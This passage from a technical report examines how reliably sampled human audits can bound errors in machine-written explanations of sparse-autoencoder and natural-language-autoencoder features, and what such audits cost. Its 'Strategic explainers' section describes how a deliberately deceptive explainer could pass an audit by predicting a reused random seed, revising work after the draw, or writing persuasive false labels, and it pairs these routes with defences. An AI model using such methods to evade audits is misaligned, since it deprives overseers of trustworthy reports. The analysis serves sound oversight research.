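*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with 96 such dictionaries, each with 16,384 features, for one layer of the older model GPT-2. It counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7 (identical directions have a similarity of 1). On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other dictionaries, so a second dictionary would lack a match for about 4,100 of the first one's features. If a sample of 300 explanations contains no errors, the bound still allows up to 163 wrong explanations in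 the whole dictionary. The choice of dictionary may therefore affect an audit more than the errors that the bound limits.

The loss is smaller than the count suggests. Features that almost never reappeared were active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones) and mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them harmed the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable features. As a group, they covered much the same region of the activations in every dictionary, which suggests that each dictionary divides that region differently. An accurate explanation of such a feature can therefore still describe only one of many possible divisions.

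A dictionary can reconstruct well without having found stable features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched any in the reference. With 50 million tokens, the share was 29%. These percentages are not comparable with those from the GPT-2 study, because the test for a match was stricter here.

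The most favourable recent evidence on whether features recur across dictionaries comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). About 70% of the features in their dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for an older statistical method. They studied models that convert whole texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison, so the result may not hold for chat models.

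Peng and colleagues explain their findings with a theory that a dictionary captures the most common features first and adds rarer ones as it grows. If they are right, the features any dictionary misses are mainly the rarest, and a hidden behaviour that seldom appears would probably depend on those. An auditor can train a second dictionary to check whether a conclusion still holds, but the second dictionary needs its own random sample before anyone can state a bound for it.

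### Natural language autoencoders have no fixed list

A sparse autoencoder gives the team a finite list of features to sample. A natural language autoencoder can keep producing new texts, so a bound can cover only a saved collection of them. The bound doesn't cover even a repeat of the same investigation, because the system picks its words partly at random and gives a different text when run again on the same activation.

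Checking is especially important because these systems' training does not require their text to be true. It rewards the verbaliser, the model that writes the text, when its partner, the reconstructor, can use the text to recover something close to the original activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

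Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false statements at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat during training. In one example, the passage was about Korean historical records, and the text named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

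In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. A language model split each text into claims and compared them with the passage that the model under study had been reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the passage or contradicted it. Some of the unsupported claims may correctly describe what the model was computing, but the passage can't be used to check this. The texts were still informative, since a language model that saw only the text picked the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. But when Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

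They also cite a mid-2026 experiment, on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, that tested how much the outcome depends on the example texts used to start the training. The autoencoder started on ordinary examples explained 0.70 of the variance, and a language model judged 7.6% of its final claims plausible, down from 21% before the reconstruction training. The one started on deliberately false examples explained almost as much variance, 0.68, but only 0.7% of its claims were judged plausible. Reconstruction scores therefore could not show which autoencoder had learned from false examples. Both autoencoders were small and had little training data, so the low percentages themselves may not apply to larger ones.

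In a related test, Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor as the judge. It had an advantage over any human checker because it could compare each text with the real activation. It ranked the right text above one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons, but ranked the original above a fluent text that differed only in one false claim just 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the second result is not clearly better than guessing. It is also only a rough indication because the test treated the verbaliser's original text as true, although such texts often contain errors.

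Training can reduce errors but may do so by making the texts less specific. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate when applied in a short final phase, but it made the texts vague when applied throughout training. For a notice about a Korean language event, the ordinary autoencoder named the wrong universities, while the one trained with the reward and penalty throughout described an academic event that probably took place at some university. A spot-check that counts only false statements would score the vaguer text higher, so the test should also require the text to be specific enough to use.

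If a text counts as wrong whenever it contains a false claim, nearly all texts will fail. A better test is whether the theme the auditor relied on is present. Even this test works only for claims about the passage. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that anyone can catch invented details by looking at the original text, but that claims about the model's internal reasoning are harder to verify. If checkers skip those claims because they cannot test them, a clean sample of any size gives no bound on their error rate.

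### A clean list or a reliable process

An endless stream of output can still have a guarantee if the claim is about the process that produces it. For example, in *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn existing mathematics problems into small programs, each of which generates new versions of a problem and computes the answers. Experts checked 209 new versions from 149 programs and found no errors.

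For those 209 questions there is nothing left to estimate, because the experts checked them all. The bound that Cheng and colleagues give concerns the next question that the programs generate. By the formula for a clean sample,

1 − 0.05^(1/209) = 1.4%,

so they can be 95% confident that its chance of being wrong is below 1.4%. Versions from the same program may share a mistake, however. Counting each program only once replaces 209 with 149 and raises the bound to 2.0%.

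The 1.4% figure applies to more questions from the same 149 programs, in the same proportions. It holds even if some programs are faulty, because every check was a separate random draw from its program. The 2.0% figure is safer for questions from new programs, because the number of programs then matters more than the number of questions. Any claim about new programs also assumes that the new problems resemble the old ones.

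Clustered errors do not invalidate a guarantee based on a simple random sample from a fixed list, but they can invalidate a broader claim about the explainer. Suppose a team checks 300 explanations from one dictionary, finds no errors, and wants to trust the same explainer on future dictionaries. Because all 300 checks come from one dictionary, they provide only one observation of how the explainer performs on a new one. To rule out, with 95% confidence, that the explainer fails on at least 5% of dictionaries, the team would need to test 59 randomly chosen dictionaries and find that it succeeds on every one.

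### Repairing the sample

Suppose checkers find six wrong explanations in a sample of 300 from a dictionary of 16,384. The team rewrites the six and reports that all 300 are now right. The rest of the dictionary has not changed, so the bound must still be calculated from the original six errors. That gives an upper bound of 3.9% on the error rate, so more than 600 explanations may still be wrong. Calculating the bound as if the sample had contained no errors would wrongly lower that limit to 163.

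Repair works differently when people check every item, because they don't have to infer anything about unchecked ones. Cheng and colleagues also generated 2,299 harder problems, for which they had no known answers to compare. Experts examined all of them and accepted 1,733. The researchers corrected many of the rest at the source of each error, and experts examined the corrected versions and accepted 454 more.

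If the six wrong explanations have a common cause, such as a misreading of computer code, the team can change the explainer's instructions and rewrite the whole dictionary. This may remove hundreds of errors that nobody found. But the rewritten explanations are a new population, and the old sample of 300 features no longer represents it fairly, because the team studied those features to choose the new instructions. The new explanations will probably be better for those features than for others, so the team needs a new random sample to measure how much the rest has improved.

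### Auditing until the dictionary passes

A new sample brings a different danger if the team can keep drawing until one looks clean. With a miss risk of 5%, a dictionary exactly at the error limit fails a single audit 95% of the time. Over ten independent audits, it passes at least one with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

For audits of 299 checks with no errors allowed, the limit is 1%. Ten attempts would still protect well against much worse dictionaries, since one with 2% of its explanations wrong would pass at least once only about 2.4% of the time. But the repeated attempts effectively loosen the limit to about 1.75%, the lowest error rate against which the team still has 95% protection. The failed audits are also evidence. At an error rate of 1%, the ten samples would contain about 30 wrong explanations, and a report that mentioned only the clean sample would omit them all.

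A team can allow for several attempts by dividing the miss risk among them. If it plans up to ten audits and wants a total risk of 5%, each audit may have a risk of 0.5%. For a 1% limit, that requires 528 clean checks per audit instead of 299. If the team does not know how many attempts it will need, it can start with a risk of 2.5% and halve it each time, which keeps the total below 5% however many audits it runs. At the same 1% limit, the first three audits would need 368, 437 and 505 clean checks, and each later one would need about 69 more than the last. This also works if the team repairs the dictionary between audits, provided that it draws a new sample every time.

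Changing the test after seeing the results can undermine a guarantee as much as changing the sample. In the deception audit by Fogliato and colleagues, the share of conversations that passed ranged from 80% to 95%, depending on which of three language models judged them. The choice of judge also changed which AI system scored best. One judge passed GPT-5.5 more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (82% against 64%), while another passed Opus more often (97% against 80%). A team that is free to choose its checkers or score threshold after seeing the results can change the outcome in the same way, even if it never draws another sample.

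Doing the work in the right order prevents most of these problems. The team first freezes the list and stores a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits a single explanation. It then writes down the test, the sample size, the number of errors it will allow and the number of attempts before drawing the sample. If it later repairs anything beyond the sampled explanations, it freezes the new list and draws a new sample. It should report every audit, including those the dictionary failed.

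### What fine-tuning does to an old audit

Fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, changes how the model behaves but leaves the explanations the same. A feature that responded to polite phrases when people checked its explanation may now respond to something else as well, which would make the explanation wrong. The bound still holds, but only for the model as it was before fine-tuning.

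The size of the change is hard to predict. In the study of models that became broadly misaligned after narrow training, the average activity of 7% to 27% of features changed. If the old bound was 1% and only the explanations of those features could have become wrong, the bound for the new model would be 8% to 28%. Most of the affected explanations would probably still be right, since a feature can become more active without changing its meaning. But some features may change meaning with no change in average activity, and the training may add behaviour that no feature in the old dictionary captures.

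There is little direct evidence on whether explanations survive fine-tuning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their natural language autoencoders transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but say they did not study this carefully. Their report is also about the verbaliser as a whole, so it does not show how many explanations of individual features would survive.

Repeating the audit is safer and takes no more work than the first audit, because the number of checks hardly depends on the length of the list. Before the new sample is drawn, a computer can run the old excerpts through the new model and compare each feature's activity with the earlier record. Auditors can then put the features that changed most in a separate stratum and sample it more heavily. The others still need some checks, for the same reason that unflagged explanations do.

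### Strategic explainers

The sampling formulas hold even when errors are deliberate. If the team fixes the list first and then makes a secret random draw, an explainer that deliberately writes false explanations gains nothing by hiding them in a particular layer or among ordinary-looking features. But if the explainer can predict the draw, it can make every sampled explanation correct and be certain to pass. It could do so if the team reuses a published starting number for its random generator. It could also pass if the team lets it revise its work after the draw. A public lottery held after the team has published the list's fingerprint would prevent both, and would assure outsiders that the team had not picked a favourable sample.

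Keeping the sample secret does not help against an explainer that makes very few errors, since a sample of practical size would probably miss them. It also doesn't stop the explainer from making its errors convincing. If 1,000 of a million explanations were false, 3,000 perfect checks would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. If the false explanations were so persuasive that checkers recognised only one in five of those they saw, the chance would fall to 45%.

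Planted errors are a weak guide to how well checkers would detect the deceptive feature labels that Kim and colleagues mention, because a strategic explainer can avoid the kinds of mistake a team would plant. A better defence is to have checkers predict a feature's activity from its explanation and compare their predictions with the recorded activations, which the explainer cannot alter. Persuasive wording then does little to help a false explanation pass, unless the saved excerpts include none of the cases that would expose it.

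## How large have human checks been, and what would an adequate one cost?

Most published human checks of sparse-autoencoder features have covered between 30 and about 400 features. A random sample of 100 explanations with no errors bounds the error rate at about 3%, so the larger checks could have supported a useful bound. They don't, because the researchers mostly wanted to compare autoencoder designs or find out whether an automated judge agreed with people. Neither aim requires a random sample of explanations or a fixed test of what counts as wrong.

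### What people have checked so far

The largest early checks tested features rather than machine-written explanations. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, asked raters to judge 342 randomly sampled features without knowing which autoencoder each came from. The raters wrote an explanation if they could find one, then answered yes, maybe or no to whether the feature was interpretable. With these answers counted as 2, 1 and 0, the gated design scored 0.13 higher than the standard one, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26, so 342 features were barely enough to tell the two designs apart.

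Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, collected similar ratings for 405 features, five from each of 81 dictionaries. If all 405 had been drawn at random and had passed, the bound for the 81 dictionaries together would be 0.7%. For any single dictionary, with only five checks, it would be 45%. In the same study, the language model Gemini Flash wrote and scored explanations for 1,000 features in each of 154 dictionaries. No person graded any of those 154,000 explanations. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which accompanied the first Gemma Scope release, repeated the earlier human ratings and reported no new ones. Only 135 of the 405 ratings were for the type of autoencoder in the release.

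Two studies from 2025 also left explanations out. In one, Paulo and Belrose themselves looked at five excerpts for each of 56 features and tried to pick the one that did not activate the feature. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but scored below 30% on one feature in seven. If the 56 were a random sample, up to 24% of all features could be that hard to interpret. The share of wrong explanations could be higher still, since an explainer can also misdescribe a feature that people find clear.

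In the other study, Tian and colleagues had people check whether machine-written test texts resembled the excerpts that activate a feature. Annotators called 79% of 62 such texts indistinguishable from the real excerpts, compared with 83% of additional real excerpts included as a control. They saw only features with an automated score of at least 0.9. In the million-feature dictionary that the researchers analysed most closely, only 1,347 of 10,000 sampled features reached that score after earlier filtering, so the check provides little evidence about the other 87%.

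Human checks of machine-written explanations have often been meant to test the automated judge. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations on a four-point scale, using 700 excerpts in total. The ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with the best automated score, but there was no pass mark, so we can't count how many of the 81 were wrong. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators used explanations of 30 features to predict activity, and 97.3% of their predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini. The correlation between the human and automated scores was only 0.74. This correlation is probably more informative than the match rate, because people and models can easily agree about excerpts unrelated to the explanation.

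*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions of 250 features automatically, but its human check covered only 40 features. Its agent describes what activates a feature, what the feature promotes in the model's output, and how the two are connected. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu. The agent's descriptions passed all the automated tests for 200 of the 250 features. Two researchers rated the 40 features, which were chosen to cover different layers and scores, and their verdicts on the connection matched the automated judge's for 38 and 37 of them. Even if the 40 were a simple random sample, three disagreements would be compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 18%. A second language model disagreed with the judge on about 20% of these verdicts.

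The checks closest to an audit asked whether people could use an explanation to predict activity. If a right explanation always leads to the correct choice in the two-text test in *SAEExplainer*, and a wrong one leaves the reader guessing, the annotators' results imply that about a quarter of the paper's own explanations were wrong, and about three quarters of those from Neuronpedia. This is a rough estimate from a strict test, and one choice per feature cannot show which explanations were wrong.

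Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, studied features of a system that searches medical literature. Five medical experts read descriptions of 30 features and predicted, for each feature, whether it would be active on one passage. Their combined answers were right for 27 of the 30. In all three mistakes, the experts predicted that the feature would be inactive but it was active, which suggests that those descriptions were too narrow.

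The 30 features were drawn at random from only the 60 with the highest automated scores in a dictionary of 3,072. If each mistake counts as a wrong explanation, the experts' result implies with 95% confidence that at most 12 of those 60 explanations are wrong. It gives no bound for the other 3,012, whose explanations are probably worse. Bouchacourt and Brison describe the human check as small.

The table lists these studies and two from earlier sections, the crowd study of neurons and DECODE. The last column shows the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate for a sample of the same size, if the sample were random and people found no wrong explanations in it. None of the studies met both conditions for a whole dictionary.

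| Study | What people checked | Checkers | Result | Bound if random and clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* | 342 random features | Groups of 5 and 7 raters | Two designs about equally interpretable | 0.9% |
| *Jumping Ahead* | 405 features, 5 per dictionary | 5 raters | Three designs about equally interpretable | 0.7% |
| Paulo and colleagues | 81 explanations | Human raters | Correlation of 0.69 with best automated score | 3.6% |
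| Paulo and Belrose | 56 features from four layers | The researchers | 65% correct | 5.2% |
| Tian and colleagues | 62 texts for high-scoring features | Blinded annotators | 79% indistinguishable from real excerpts | 4.7% |
| Oikarinen and colleagues (crowd study) | 200 random neurons | Crowd workers | Average correlation of about 0.2 for best method | 1.5% |
| *SAEExplainer* | 50 features | 3 annotators | 31 to 43.67 correct, depending on the explainer | 5.8% |
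| *C²R* | 30 features from two designs | 3 annotators | 97.3% of predictions matched the model's | 9.5% |
| Liu, Li and colleagues | 40 of 250 features, stratified | 2 researchers | 38 and 37 verdicts matched the judge's | 7.2% |
| Bouchacourt and Brison | 30 random features from the top 60 | 5 medical experts | 27 correct | 9.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | 233 features, mostly recommended by the tool | 3 experts | 47 to 58% of each expert's features well explained | 1.3% |

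### The price of auditing a million explanations

DECODE provides realistic figures for estimating the cost of a proper audit. Kim and colleagues paid their experts $70 an hour, and each label took 28 to 65 seconds, depending on the expert and the task. At that rate, a one-minute check costs about $1.17.

Ruling out an error rate of 0.1% in a dictionary of a million explanations takes 2,995 checks with no errors, which is about 50 hours of work and $3,500. Any research group that can train a large dictionary can afford this, but passing is difficult, because the checks have a 90% chance of finding no errors only if about 35 or fewer of the million explanations are wrong. Current explanations seem to be far less accurate than that. If half of them were inadequate, roughly as the DECODE experts found for the features they labelled, the first ten checks would almost certainly include a bad one,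 and the audit would fail within ten minutes.

Catching rare errors costs far more. If ten explanations in a million are wrong, people have to check about 259,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten. That takes 4,300 hours, or a little over two years of full-time work for one person, and costs about $300,000. At the prices Paulo and colleagues used, writing and judging the million explanations automatically would cost about $6,000.

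With 30 million explanations and the same ten errors, the audit grows to about 7.8 million checks, 130,000 hours and $9 million. Reading all 30 million would cost an estimated $35 million.

A team with only a million explanations might do better to read them all. That would cost about $1.2 million, roughly four times as much as the sample, but perfect checkers would find all ten errors instead of probably finding at least one.

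These prices leave out the work of following up on errors. If 2% of the million explanations are wrong for ordinary reasons, the 259,000 checks will also find about 5,200 such errors. Investigating them at one hour each adds about 5,200 hours and $360,000, more than the checks themselves.

### Slower checks and missed errors

One minute is probably too short for a thorough check. In DECODE, labelling the 233 reference features took about eight hours, or two minutes each. Checking the 40 excerpts required by the rule suggested earlier would take over three minutes at five seconds each, even if a computer had already found them. Testing a claim about the feature's effect on the output would take longer.

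The next table shows how the totals change if a check takes ten minutes, and if checkers recognise only 80% of the wrong explanations they see. It assumes no false alarms and leaves out follow-up investigations.

| Aim | 1 minute, s = 1 | 10 minutes, s = 1 | 1 minute, s = 0.8 | 10 minutes, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out an error rate of 0.1% | 50 hours, $3,500 | 500 hours, $35,000 | 62 hours, $4,400 | 620 hours, $44,000 |
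| Catch one of 10 errors in 1 million | 4,300 hours, $300,000 | 43,000 hours, $3.0 million | 5,400 hours, $380,000 | 54,000 hours, $3.8 million |
| Catch one of 10 errors in 30 million | 130,000 hours, $9.1 million | 1.3 million hours, $91 million | 160,000 hours, $11 million | 1.6 million hours, $113 million |

The time each check takes affects the total checking time much more than a sensitivity of 0.8 does. If a one-minute check recognises 80% of errors and a ten-minute check recognises all of them, an hour of quick checks catches eight times as many errors as an hour of slow ones. Slow checks catch more per hour only for errors that a quick check would recognise less than a tenth of the time. Important errors may well be this hard to recognise quickly. For example, someone who spends a minute on the explanation about polite phrases in business letters is unlikely to find the cases it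 leaves out.

### Can a developer buy its way out?

A large AI developer could pay for most of the audits in the table. The $300,000 audit would be a small expense, and even $9 million might be acceptable if an important decision depended on the result. Spending more helps less when checkers fail to recognise errors. If people read all million explanations once with a sensitivity of 0.8, they would have only an 11% chance of finding all ten errors. Three readings would raise this to 92% and cost about $3.5 million, but only if the readers' mistakes were independent and none of the ten errors looked right to everyone.

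Finding enough qualified people may also be difficult. A developer would need about 260 people working full-time to finish 130,000 hours of checking in three months. If each check took ten minutes and sensitivity were 0.8, it would need more than 3,000. Kim and colleagues chose a case study with three experts over a larger controlled study, partly because the field is young and the task requires extensive specialist knowledge. They did not test whether less experienced people could do the work. Checking some features also requires experts in other subjects, as in the medical study.

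More people could do the checking if the task were simpler. The annotators in *C²R* were university recruits with high-school-level English, and predicting which excerpts activate a feature requires no knowledge of sparse autoencoders. A developer could measure how well such annotators detect errors by planting 200 known errors among the explanations. At one minute each, these would add little more than three hours of checking. Preparing realistic errors would take longer, and the annotators might still miss errors that require technical knowledge to recognise.

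The developer would also have to repeat the audit for each new version of the model. If it released a version every three months, it would need the 260 checkers permanently.
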